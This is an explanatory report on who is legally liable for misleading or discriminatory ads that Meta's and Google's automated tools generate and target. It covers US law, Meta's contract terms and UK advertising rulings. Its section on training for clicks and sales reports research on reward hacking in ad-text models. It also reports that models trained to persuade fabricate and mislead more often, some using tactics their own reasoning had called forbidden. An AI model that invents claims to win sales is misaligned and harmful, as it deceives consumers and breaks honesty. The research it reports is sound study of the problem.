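# Who Is Liable for Misleading or Discriminatory Ads Generated and Targeted by AI

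## How an automated ad is made and who could be liable for it

Automated advertising is online advertising in which software does most of the work that copywriters, designers and media buyers once did. The software writes the text, makes or alters the pictures, chooses who sees the ads and revises all of this as sales come in. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells such a service called Advantage+. Google's nearest equivalent is Performance Max, a campaign type introduced in 2021 that uses one set of materials across Search, YouTube, Gmail and Google's other ad space. An older Google tool, Dynamic Search Ads, automates less of the work, writing the headlines of search ads from the advertiser's website.

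When such an ad misleads people, or reaches some groups but not others, up to three parties could be liable. The advertiser is the business whose product the ad promotes, whether or not it wrote or saw the ad. The platform is the company that sells the ad space and runs the system that generates, targets or delivers ads. The model maker is the company that built the model that generated the ad. This may be the platform itself (Meta has its own image model, Muse Image) or an outside firm.

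An imaginary company with four employees sells capsules for stiff joints. It gives a platform the address of its product page and a budget of $50 a day. On the page, the company accurately states that researchers have studied one of the ingredients in clinical trials. The platform's system uses the page to write 40 versions of an ad, and one of them contains the words "clinically proven", although nobody has run a trial of the capsules themselves. Over the next three weeks, the platform shows the ad mostly to older women, a group the company didn't ask it to target, and nobody at the company reads the "clinically proven" version.

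### How much of the automation has launched

The example goes slightly beyond what Meta sells. On 2 June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted AI to create and target whole ads by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, an advertiser would provide a budget and either a product image or a web address, and Meta's software would produce the pictures, video and text, choose the audience and decide between Facebook and Instagram. At the time, Meta's tools mostly made variations of existing ads or small adjustments to them, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Use GenAI to Automate Ad Creation and Targeting*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the goal was for a business to name its objective and its price, and then "we just deliver as many results as we can", as quoted in EMARKETER's *AI-driven ad creation could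 give Meta more control, decrease need for agencies*.

Ad buying was automated first. Meta had finished rolling out set-up flows that automate sales, app and lead campaigns from the beginning by the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the "end-to-end" Advantage+ products had an annual run-rate above $75 billion, a little under a third of Meta's ad revenue at that quarter's pace. The figure probably measures automated buying more than automated writing, because a campaign qualifies as Advantage+ based on its budget, audience and placement settings, regardless of who wrote the ad.

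The creative side is less automated. Li counted over 9 million small businesses that use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, but that presumably includes businesses that only let Meta touch up a picture. In June 2026 Meta presented an "end-to-end creative solution" that analyses past results, generates new ads and tests them. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that only select advertisers had it at first. According to TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026), the advertiser's remaining job is to supply context, such as catalogue data and brand assets, which is still more than a link and a budget. In October, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a chat assistant that remembers more and can do more by itself, and reported that Meta was testing the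 import of brand guidelines. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) covered a studio in which marketers generate different versions of one video.

None of these takes an address and a budget and produces a finished campaign in a single step. On the evidence up to October 2026, Meta has automated most of the stages but has not launched the combined product it planned for the end of the year. A seller who accepts the suggestions and keeps the default settings can still get close to what that product would do.

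### One campaign from start to finish

*Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) lists the inputs an Advantage+ advertiser supplies as an objective, a budget, a country and a set of assets, meaning the raw pictures, video and text. Full Advantage+ status then depends on three settings. The budget must be set for the whole campaign so that software can divide it, the audience must be open or nearly so, and the campaign must include every place where Meta shows ads. Excluding even one placement removes the status from the whole campaign, which gives the seller a fairly strong reason to leave the settings alone. The seller's choice of objective is important because it determines which measured result the optimiser, the software that selects or changes ads and audiences, is set to raise. The seller in the example picks sales and gives no instruction about what the ads may claim.

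Someone at the seller can in principle see all of these settings, but some of them change without a decision by the advertiser. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody there had made, because an account update had opted the company into a generative feature. The agency Exverus described sitelinks (extra links under an ad), translations and generated images appearing in campaigns, sometimes where nobody had enabled the features. REI, an outdoor retailer, had a similar experience with an altered picture in June 2026.

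Next the system generates the versions. Meta's text tool suggests different angles for a message based on the results of past ads and what Meta's systems have gathered about the business (PPC Land, 2026), and Meta has been extending it from headlines to words inside the image. Forty versions is modest compared with the 150 combinations that Meta advertised as the maximum when it launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022. For summer 2026, Meta also planned software that would take a product's title, price, availability and description and assemble an ad for each viewer in real time. A seller can check those four fields but can't read the finished ad beforehand, because it doesn't exist until somebody opens the app. For ads that do exist in advance, Meta was testing an approval workflow in June 2026 that lets a team comment on changes and agree on them before the ads run.

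Google's tools can also make it unclear who wrote an ad. In Performance Max, an advertiser supplies a web address and some assets, and Google can suggest further text and images. Under a setting called final URL expansion, Google may also send people to a different page of the site and write a headline to match. Dynamic Search Ads work from the website alone. In one case before the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertiser and Google disagreed about where a phrase came from. Phlo Clinic, an online clinic, ran a search ad in December 2024 with the words "Weight loss Injections", which amounted to advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. Phlo told the ASA that the tool had generated the text from the user's search term. Google said that such headlines come from the advertiser's own website and that advertisers choose whether to use the tool. The published assessment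 does not settle which account is right. The ASA upheld the complaint against Phlo based on how consumers would understand the words.

Platforms review ads before and while they run. Meta states in its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* that it uses automated review and, in some instances, manual review, that the process may miss violations, and that advertisers are responsible for obeying the law. The software compares the ad with Meta's policies. It does not request evidence of a trial, so it cannot tell whether one supports the phrase "clinically proven". The seller sees only an approval or a rejection, and an approval is little evidence that the ad is legal. In the Phlo case, Google told the ASA that the ad did not comply with Google's own policies, even though Google's tool had assembled the ad and Google had shown it.

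Targeting, the choice of who is eligible to see an ad, used to be the step advertisers controlled most. Under the automated audience setting, Rijo writes, whatever an advertiser enters becomes a suggestion, and only location and minimum age remain as practical hard limits. Google treats the audience descriptions in Performance Max in much the same way, as signals to start from. So if the seller types "men and women over 40 with an interest in hiking", it has only made a suggestion. It can see what it typed and which limits hold, but the eligible audience is close to every adult in the country.

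Delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible people actually see the ad, and at this stage the older women enter the story. At Meta, a retrieval system named Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands for each viewing, and a model named GEM ranks what is left. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta introduced a system that uses language models to consider ad content and user preferences together and to predict the best ad for each person. The ranking feeds an auction. Meta has long described the winner as the ad with the highest total value:

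total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, in this case buy. Suppose Meta's software bids $20 per purchase on the seller's behalf (the bidding strategy that Meta recommends has no cap), and the quality term is equal for all ads and can be ignored. The model predicts a purchase rate of 0.6% for a woman of 64, which makes the ad worth 12 cents, and 0.2% for a man of 30, which makes it worth 4 cents. If a rival ad is worth 8 cents for each of them, the woman sees the ad for the capsules and the man sees the rival ad. After a hundred thousand such auctions, the audience consists largely of older women, though nobody at either company chose them. Meta's reports break results down by age and gender, so the seller could discover the pattern afterwards, but not the reason for it.

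When the results come back, the system moves money towards the versions that sell. The newer creative tool also uses those versions as material for the next round, so that each test informs the next creative decision, according to PPC Land. If "clinically proven" sells capsules, the version with that phrase will get more of the $50 a day, and the tool may make new versions from it. The seller can see figures for each version and would find the phrase at the top of the list by sorting them by sales, but a business with four employees bought the service to avoid this work.

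### What could make the ad unlawful

A claim is anything an ad conveys to a reasonable consumer, in words or images, expressly or by implication. A picture of a doctor holding the capsules could convey much the same claim as the words. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising, set out its test for misleading ads in a 1983 policy statement. The ad must contain a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. A false statement that a trial has proved a health product works easily meets this test.

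The FTC also requires advertisers to have evidence for a claim, known as substantiation, before they make it. If an ad names a level of proof, such as "clinically proven," the advertiser must have at least that level. The seller had no trial on file when the ad ran, so it is in breach even if the capsules work. The UK advertising code likewise requires documentary evidence in advance. To comply with such rules, an advertiser must know which claims its ads could make, so the seller would have to read every version first or limit the tool to claims it can already support. Only the second is possible when software assembles the ad at the moment of viewing.

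Who an ad is delivered to can also affect whether it is deceptive. When an ad is directed at a particular group, the FTC judges it as a reasonable member of that group would. Older women with painful joints, for example, may take "clinically proven" more seriously than the average Facebook user. It is unclear whether an ad is directed at a group that only the optimiser picked out, because the FTC's 1983 statement was based on the assumption that the advertiser has an audience in mind.

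Discrimination is a separate wrong, and American law recognises two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The distinction hardly matters for capsules, because the main federal statutes cover housing, employment and credit, not the sale of supplements, although some state laws, such as California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, apply to businesses generally. For a warehouse job ad, however, the auction's effect on who sees the ad becomes a legal problem. An employer who restricts the ad to men commits disparate treatment. An employer who leaves the audience open may face a disparate impact claim if the optimiser shows the ad to four men for every woman because clicks from men cost less. In employment law,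 the challenger must then show that the practice causes the disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, but the challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused. None of these steps requires proof of intent. The two kinds of claim are harder to distinguish if the delivery model uses sex, or a proxy for it, to make its predictions.

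### Who answers for an ad that nobody wrote

Advertisers are strictly liable under the basic rule against deceptive advertising, so the FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, knew what the ad contained or was careless. It has to establish whose product the ad promoted, what claim consumers would take from it and what evidence the seller held. None of these depends on whether a human wrote the ad, and for the same reason Phlo's explanation about its tool did not help it under the British code. Knowledge may still affect the sanction. For example, civil penalties for breaking an FTC rule require actual knowledge or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply.

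The platform's position is different as long as the law treats it as a helper, because secondary liability, which is liability for helping another party's wrong, usually requires knowledge of that wrong. Under American common law, the helper must generally know that the other party's conduct is wrongful and give it substantial assistance. Assistance is easy to show in the example, since the platform's software performed nearly every step. Knowledge is harder to show, because courts ordinarily determine what a company knew from what its employees knew, and no employee read the sentence before a classifier passed it. At a traditional agency, a copywriter would have typed "clinically proven" and could be asked under oath what trial it referred to, but the automated ad has no such witness.

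Once a customer or regulator has complained to the platform about an ad, somebody there knows about the problem, and a rule that requires knowledge can apply. Until then, the rule gives the company a reason not to check its ads. The doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it, only partly corrects this, because it generally requires a belief that the particular fact is very probable. Knowing in general that models make things up may not be enough.

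Plaintiffs can get around this difficulty by arguing that the platform made the claim itself. If Meta's model wrote the decisive words, Meta could be liable for them, and under a strict rule its ignorance would be no more of a defence than the seller's. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content provided by someone else. If the seller had typed "clinically proven" into a form, the platform would have had a conventional defence under the statute. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it, so one ad can have two providers. Here the seller's page mentioned clinical trials of an ingredient, and the model added "proven". Two lawsuits against Meta, Bouck and Suddeth, test whether a platform loses its protection by making a contribution like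 that. Section 230 does not protect the seller from liability for its own claims, and the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union have no equally broad counterpart.

Contracts can also change who bears the cost. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, described revised terms under which advertisers would be "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, even when Meta switches those features on itself. Rijo relied on the trade magazine Adweek's reading of the terms. Earlier wording quoted by Adweek already made advertisers responsible for AI output, but the clause was worded as if they had chosen to use the tools. Meta first moved the start date from 30 October 2026 to 20 November, after publishers complained about a different part of the terms (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher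 complaints*). On 10 November, Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the new terms would not take effect on 20 November either.

The pause leaves the seller in a worse position than it might expect. A contract between the seller and Meta does not bind the FTC or a disappointed customer, so it cannot determine who is liable to them. It can determine who ultimately pays, and Meta's existing terms already largely do this, as Rijo notes. Advertisers must indemnify Meta, meaning they cover its losses if a third party sues, while Meta's own liability to an advertiser is capped at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. For a seller three weeks into a campaign at $50 a day, the cap is $1,050.

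## What happens to claims when a model is trained for clicks or sales

Neither the seller of the joint capsules nor any engineer at the platform asked for the words "clinically proven". A language model can produce such a phrase by ordinary error, because supplement ads often mention proof and the model writes what plausibly comes next. Training on clicks or sales can also lead to such claims. If ads with stronger claims get more clicks, a model trained on clicks will tend to make stronger claims, whether or not they are true of the product.

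Adding a single word can exaggerate a claim. In an example from *Design Your Ad* (2026), a generator received a list of a sealant's selling points, including "Resists Discoloration", and wrote "Permanently Resists Discoloration". Human reviewers rejected the text as exaggerated because they had the list, which someone scrolling past the ad would not have.

### How clicks become a reward

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model that suggests variations of an ad text written by a person. An earlier version had only learned to imitate examples of rewritten ads. For AdLlama, Meta added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, the text gets a numerical score called a reward, and training adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring text more likely.

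The reward came from old ads. Advertisers on Facebook had often tested several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and targeting the same. Meta's researchers arranged these texts in about 7 million pairs and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better of the two. They then trained a reward model, a separate model that scores ad text, on the assumption that

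probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives "made for stiff joints" a score of 0.6 and "clinically proven for stiff joints" a score of 1.0. The difference of 0.4 means it predicts about a 60% chance that the second text has the higher click rate. On pairs it had not seen, the real reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But even a slight preference in the scores can push the model being trained steadily in one direction over a long training run.

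In the last stage the text model wrote ads, and an algorithm adjusted it to raise this quantity:

score − β × drift from the starting model − α × length

The drift penalty, weighted by β, keeps the model close to how it wrote before, and the length penalty, weighted by α, counteracts a tendency to write ever longer ads.

No term in the formula measures truth. The reward model receives the prompt along with the ad, so in principle it could learn to give lower scores to claims the prompt doesn't support. But it learns from clicks, and people click before they find out whether the capsules work. The drift penalty offers some indirect protection if the starting model rarely made unsupported claims, although it applies to new phrases whether they are true or false.

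Training on ads written by people does little to prevent false claims. Suppose every ad in the training data was true, and companies with real trials got more clicks when they wrote "clinically proven". The reward model would correctly learn that the phrase attracts clicks, and would then give a higher score to an ad that used it for capsules nobody has tested.

Meta's team ran into a related problem called reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the score it is trained to raise. After too many training steps, the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The team used a second reward model and a small round of human preference labels to help choose which saved version of the model to keep. A reader can spot repetition in the text itself, but would need the advertiser's evidence to spot an unsupported health claim.

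The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, and advertisers created 18.5% more variations. The comparison was with an older AI model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama performs against human copywriters. The researchers also did not measure whether the ads were true, and the limitations they discuss include creativity and tone but not accuracy. The higher click-through rate is therefore not evidence either way about whether AdLlama misleads people.

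Advertisers in the test also had to select each variation before it ran, which gave them a chance to remove false claims. They lose that chance when a platform puts generated text into an ad without asking. Like Meta's work, *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for clicks, with the objective of improving on the click rate of human-written ads.

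### Do the trained models make more false claims?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured the effect on truthfulness, which Meta's test did not. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category, with 1,024 each for training and testing. The prompt told the model to write a one-paragraph sales pitch "while staying true to the provided description". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty customers based on character sketches (one sample sketch is of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each customer read two pitches for the same product and chose one.

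El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned only to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. To measure deception, they gave another model, GPT-4o, the product description and the pitch, and asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably be an unfair or deceptive practice. They based that wording on the American statute that the FTC enforces. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as "silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone.

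| Model and training | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract reports together come from different training runs. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 points and misleading pitches by 5.7%. With text feedback, sales rose by 5.9 points and misleading pitches by 14.0%. "Sales" here means how far the win rate exceeded 50% in contests between two pitches.

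The 14.0% increase is also fragile, since it amounts to roughly 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times. In two runs it flagged 26 pitches from each model, trained and untrained, so the whole difference comes from the third. They compared the check with human labels on only 20 pitches, where it missed two of the ten misleading ones and raised no false alarms on the ten clean ones. Ten clean pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would be enough to produce much of what the check flagged.

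The combined results make a stronger case. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time every run of the trained model had a higher rate than every run of the untrained one. Across both sets of customers, the average rate rose in all eight sales comparisons. But larger increases did not consistently come with larger gains in customers. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57% when it won almost no extra customers, and by 6% when it won nearly 58% of choices. The false claims may be more a by-product of the training than the reason the pitches won. A control group of models trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

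The simulated customers were also models, which may reward invention more than people would. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that made-up signs of authority, such as invented clinical trials, work well on AI systems that recommend products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They also tested the text-feedback version of Llama on human participants, who preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is decent evidence that the persuasion carries over to people, but participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test can't show whether the descriptions deceived them.

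The closest 2026 experiments use other settings, so they test the general mechanism more than the sales result. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The reward was almost entirely the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were much easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch. Against a sceptical juror, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabrications also increased when the same models had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, although the models had not been trained on either task.

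Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a similar effect in simulated haggling. When they rewarded a model only for its financial gain, the trained sellers' honesty fell by up to 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

Other results are weaker. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), continued optimisation towards a business goal raised the deception rate by only 2 percentage points, which the researchers called "directional evidence rather than a confirmed replication". *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied models that were instructed, but not specially trained, to promote sponsored books. The models used superlatives and emotional language far more for sponsored books than for others, but outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common. Much of that exaggeration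 might be lawful, since consumers don't take every superlative literally.

Training a model only to persuade probably makes false claims more common, but the size of the increase in a real advertising system is unknown.

### Adding truth to the reward

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has published the most direct evidence from a working ad system. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added rewards to an ad-writing model one at a time. With rewards only for length and format, its ads scored 0.881 on a combined measure of correctness, relevance and regulatory risk. Adding a reward for predicted conversions (clicks that lead to a purchase or another result the advertiser wants) more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, from 0.128% to 0.450%, but lowered the combined score to 0.658.

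A reward for varied wording then lowered predicted conversions to 0.320%. When the engineers finally rewarded correctness, relevance and low risk directly, the combined score rose to 0.935 and predicted conversions fell to 0.184%. The score combines correctness with relevance, so it doesn't count false claims separately. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the conversion reward had been making the ads less accurate.

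In live use, the finished system's conversion rate was 9.19% higher than that of Baidu's older system, and 94% of its ads passed the company's compliance screening, compared with 73% before. A platform can therefore give up part of the possible gain and still do better than before.

Simpler remedies look less promising. El and Zou's models already had an instruction to stay true to the description. Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of the forbidden tactics, which helped at first but less as training went on. In their written reasoning, some models identified a tactic as forbidden and then used it anyway. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed what they wrote. Penalties in the reward did cut forbidden tactics by more than half, but persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter.

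Even Baidu's reward might not catch "clinically proven". It penalises factual errors and violations of common knowledge, and the sentence about the capsules does not appear to be either. To catch it, the platform would have to ask which claims the seller can support and check every version against the answer, as the reviewers in *Design Your Ad* checked ads against their list of selling points.

### Whether false claims are foreseeable

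In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular ad. The advertiser's strict liability to the FTC doesn't depend on foreseeability, so foreseeability matters mainly for the company that set the model's training reward. That is usually the platform or the model maker, because the advertiser picks "sales" from a menu and never sees the reward formula.

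The argument is stronger than the disputed percentages suggest because platforms generate so many ads. If 2.60% of pitches are misleading, as with Llama after text feedback, a batch of 40 versions has about a 65% chance of containing at least one misleading pitch, assuming errors occur independently. At the untrained model's rate of 2.28%, the chance is still about 60%. These rates come from a small model selling electronics and may not hold for Meta's tool, but any platform that generates millions of ads should expect some false ones.

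The date of the conduct matters too, because courts generally ask what was foreseeable at the time. Meta's live test ended more than a year before El and Zou published. By 2026 Baidu's engineers were describing a penalty for "exaggerated or misleading claims" based on past violations, which strongly suggests they expected such claims. A company that trains on clicks alone after that will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen them. Its best defense may be that it reasonably relied on the advertiser, who knows whether a trial exists, to check the text. That defense is reasonable for the tool Meta tested in 2024 but weak when the advertiser never sees the ad.

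Even if a platform can foresee that one ad in forty will be false, it doesn't know which one, and secondary liability usually requires that knowledge. The experiments are more useful to a plaintiff who argues that the platform designed the reward carelessly. But courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, so a customer who only wasted $30 on capsules would probably lose. A customer who stopped taking a prescribed medicine because of the ad and became ill would have a better chance.

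## UK rulings on ads that the advertiser did not write or had never seen

In the United Kingdom, complaints about misleading ads usually go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA considers what the ad conveyed to consumers and whose product it promoted, not whether anyone could have foreseen the problem. Between 2023 and 2025 it took this approach to several ads assembled by software or a third party, including one for an eBay seller who had never seen the ad.

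### The ASA, the CAP Code and the law behind them

The ASA is an independent body funded by the advertising industry, and is neither a court nor part of the government. For over 60 years it has mainly regulated advertisers and their ads, not the companies that carry the ads, according to its *Intermediary and Platform Principles Pilot Final Report*.

Its sister body, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), writes the CAP Code, the rules for non-broadcast ads. Rule 1.8 places "primary responsibility" on marketers, the Code's word for advertisers. Agencies, publishers and other service suppliers who help to prepare or publish an ad "also accept an obligation to abide by the Code". Other rules forbid misleading ads and require advertisers to hold evidence for their claims. These rules apply regardless of what the advertiser knew or intended, so responsibility under the Code works like strict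 liability. But the ASA cannot fine a business or order it to compensate a customer, so this responsibility is not legal liability.

When the ASA upholds a complaint, it publishes a ruling that names the advertiser and tells it not to run the ad again in that form. CAP's Compliance team follows up where necessary. Its main task, according to the ASA's *Compliance Procedures*, is to get advertisers to amend or withdraw ads that clearly break the Code. The team can also ask media companies and platforms to refuse an advertiser's ads. If none of this works, the ASA can refer the case to Trading Standards, the local authority officers who enforce consumer law. Those officers decide independently whether to investigate, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* page.

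The ASA can find an ad without receiving a complaint. Its Active Ad Monitoring system uses AI to look for likely breaches, which human experts then review. The system scanned nearly 60 million ads in 2025, up from 28 million the year before, according to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. It found the Superdry and Phlo ads discussed below.

Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government regulator, to decide that a business has broken consumer law without first going to court. The CMA can then fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An ad that misleads consumers under the CAP Code will often break the Act too, although the CMA would have to establish this separately. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026) counted 20 investigations since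 the regime began, and fines of over £11.8 million between April and October 2026. The cases Cochrane describes concern matters such as hidden charges, fake reviews and how Microsoft presented changes to its subscriptions, and none concerns an ad that software wrote.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. One of its examples is an agent that runs a marketing campaign. The CMA advises that someone with suitable experience should review the campaign regularly, particularly its statements to the public. This is less demanding than approving every ad in advance, but the CMA doesn't suggest that a business which reviews its campaigns will escape responsibility for an ad it missed.

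### Three ads from Google's tools

Of the advertisers in these rulings, Superdry had the closest connection to its ad. On 30 June 2025, Google showed the clothing retailer's ad, which promised "Sustainable Style" and "a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". Superdry told the ASA that this was a Performance Max ad, so customers who clicked on it reached different pages of the website depending on what they had searched for. It also said that if a product had sustainability credentials, the product's own page set them out.

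Superdry defended the ad's wording and did not argue that Google had written it. It said consumers would understand that the products in the collection were stylish, had sustainable attributes, or both, and sent evidence that 64% of the garments, shoes and accessories it had bought in a year contained some sustainably sourced material. However, it accepted that it had produced the ad in error, because information about the products' full life cycle was not publicly available.

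In December 2025 the ASA ruled against Superdry. It decided that people were likely to take the unqualified word "sustainable" to mean that everything Superdry sold did no harm to the environment at any point from manufacture to disposal. A figure for materials, however accurate, could not prove this. The ASA mentioned Performance Max in its summary of Superdry's response but not in its reasoning.

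Lawyers have nevertheless read the ruling as a decision about automation. Dresden (2025), in *After The ASA Upholds Complaints Against Nike, Lacoste And Superdry*, wrote that it underscores the principle that automation does not reduce an advertiser's responsibility. The principle may well be right, but the Superdry ruling is weak authority for it because the company never argued that automation excused it. On the same day, the ASA ruled against Nike and Lacoste for using "sustainable" in Google search ads, and in Dresden's account neither company mentioned automation. Superdry would very probably have lost even if an employee had typed the ad and chosen one landing page for everybody.

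The ruling matters for automated campaigns because the ASA objected that the ad itself did not explain what "sustainable" meant. Relying on the landing page for that explanation is risky even when the page is fixed, and riskier if Google chooses it. *UK ASA rules unqualified sustainable fashion Google ads misleading*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, also warns that generative tools may push advertisers towards less compliant claims because those claims perform better, and that this will not be a defence. El and Zou looked for this effect in their experiments, but nothing in the Superdry ruling indicates that it happened there.

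An earlier case explicitly addresses automation, which the Superdry ruling does not. In March 2023 the ASA ruled on an ad for the underwear brand Stripe & Stare after a member of the public complained that it sexualised the young woman pictured. According to Dresden, Google's Performance Max had automatically chosen the picture from the inner pages of the company's website. *AI and Deepfakes*, a later ASA note for advertisers, reports that the model wore an unbuttoned top and that the ASA thought the image presented her as a stereotypical sexual object, which was not necessary to advertise the product. The ad had also appeared on a gaming website, which the ASA considered poor targeting. The company was "still primarily responsible", even though Google's automated tools had produced the ad.

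Stripe & Stare had published the picture but had not chosen it for this ad. A photograph that looks unremarkable among other photographs of underwear can make a different impression by itself on a gaming site, and the company was held responsible for that impression. A business that lets such a tool use its website should therefore check every image there as a possible ad. The complaint was about offence and social responsibility, not a false claim, but rule 1.8 applies to both. The word "primarily" is consistent with that rule, which allows for others to share responsibility. The ASA's note mentions no finding against Google.

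In the Phlo case, the software may have supplied the unlawful words. Phlo told the ASA that "Weight loss Injections" came from a user's search, while Google pointed to Phlo's website. Both accounts could be partly true if the search determined which of Phlo's pages the tool drew on. The source matters for judging how much control Phlo had, because Phlo could have removed the phrase from its own website but had little chance of seeing it before a customer did if the tool copied it from a search. The companies' accounts of when the ad was removed also seem to conflict. Phlo said it came down in December 2024, before the investigation started, and Google said it came down after Google learned of the investigation.

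The ASA did not need to resolve either point. All injectable weight-loss medicines are prescription-only in the UK, and rule 12.12 of the Code forbids advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. The UK's medicines regulator advised that the phrase was likely to lead people to ask for such a medicine. That was enough for a breach, regardless of who wrote the headline.

Dresden wrote that the ASA "again emphasised" in Phlo that automated formats do not excuse a breach, but the published assessment contains no such statement and doesn't mention the tool. Phlo conceded that people could take the phrase as promoting a prescription medicine, said that the tool had produced it inadvertently, and described a tighter review process. It offered the automation as an explanation and did not argue that someone else was responsible. Still, the ASA knew about the tool and upheld the case, which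 is decent evidence of how it would treat an advertiser who did make that argument.

Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, supported the same conclusion when he spoke to a conference of advertising lawyers in April 2026. Lewis Silkin's *What We Learned From The ASA's Guy Parker In Our GALA Keynote* (2026) reports his message that advertisers are responsible for what they put out, and that "we used AI" won't help much if nobody has properly checked an ad and it misleads people. The Code contains no exception for ads that were properly checked, though Parker's remark might suggest one. For example, Superdry lost even though it had certificates for its materials.

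### Two ads made from eBay listings

Golden Vape, which sells e-cigarettes, had listed its products on eBay and had not used an advertising tool. British law bans online advertising for most e-cigarettes that contain nicotine, unless they are licensed as medicines, and rule 22.12 of the CAP Code reflects the ban. Sellers may still give factual information on their own websites and in some similar unpaid spaces.

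On 22 November 2024 the ASA saw a paid Google ad for Golden Vape with a picture of a lemon and lime vape product, the words "4 in 1 Pods, Replaceable" and a price of £4.50. Shoparade.uk, an aggregator that gathers listings from other shops and sends buyers to them, had provided the ad. Golden Vape told the ASA that it had never run or approved any advertising through Google or any other platform and had no relationship with Shoparade. When it learned of the ad, it asked Shoparade to remove any unauthorised ads and links.

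eBay explained to the ASA how such an ad could exist. Anyone who sells on the site must accept an agreement that lets third parties use the listings in advertising. Sellers cannot opt out, and eBay doesn't notify them when one of its partners promotes their goods. If somebody buys through the partner's link, eBay pays the partner a fee.

In a ruling published on 14 May 2025, the ASA accepted that Shoparade had made the ad alone and that Golden Vape had been unaware of it. But it held that Golden Vape, as "the marketer", was responsible for ensuring that its ads complied. The ASA upheld the case and told both companies to keep promotions for such products out of paid Google ads. Shoparade separately breached the Code by not answering the ASA's enquiries.

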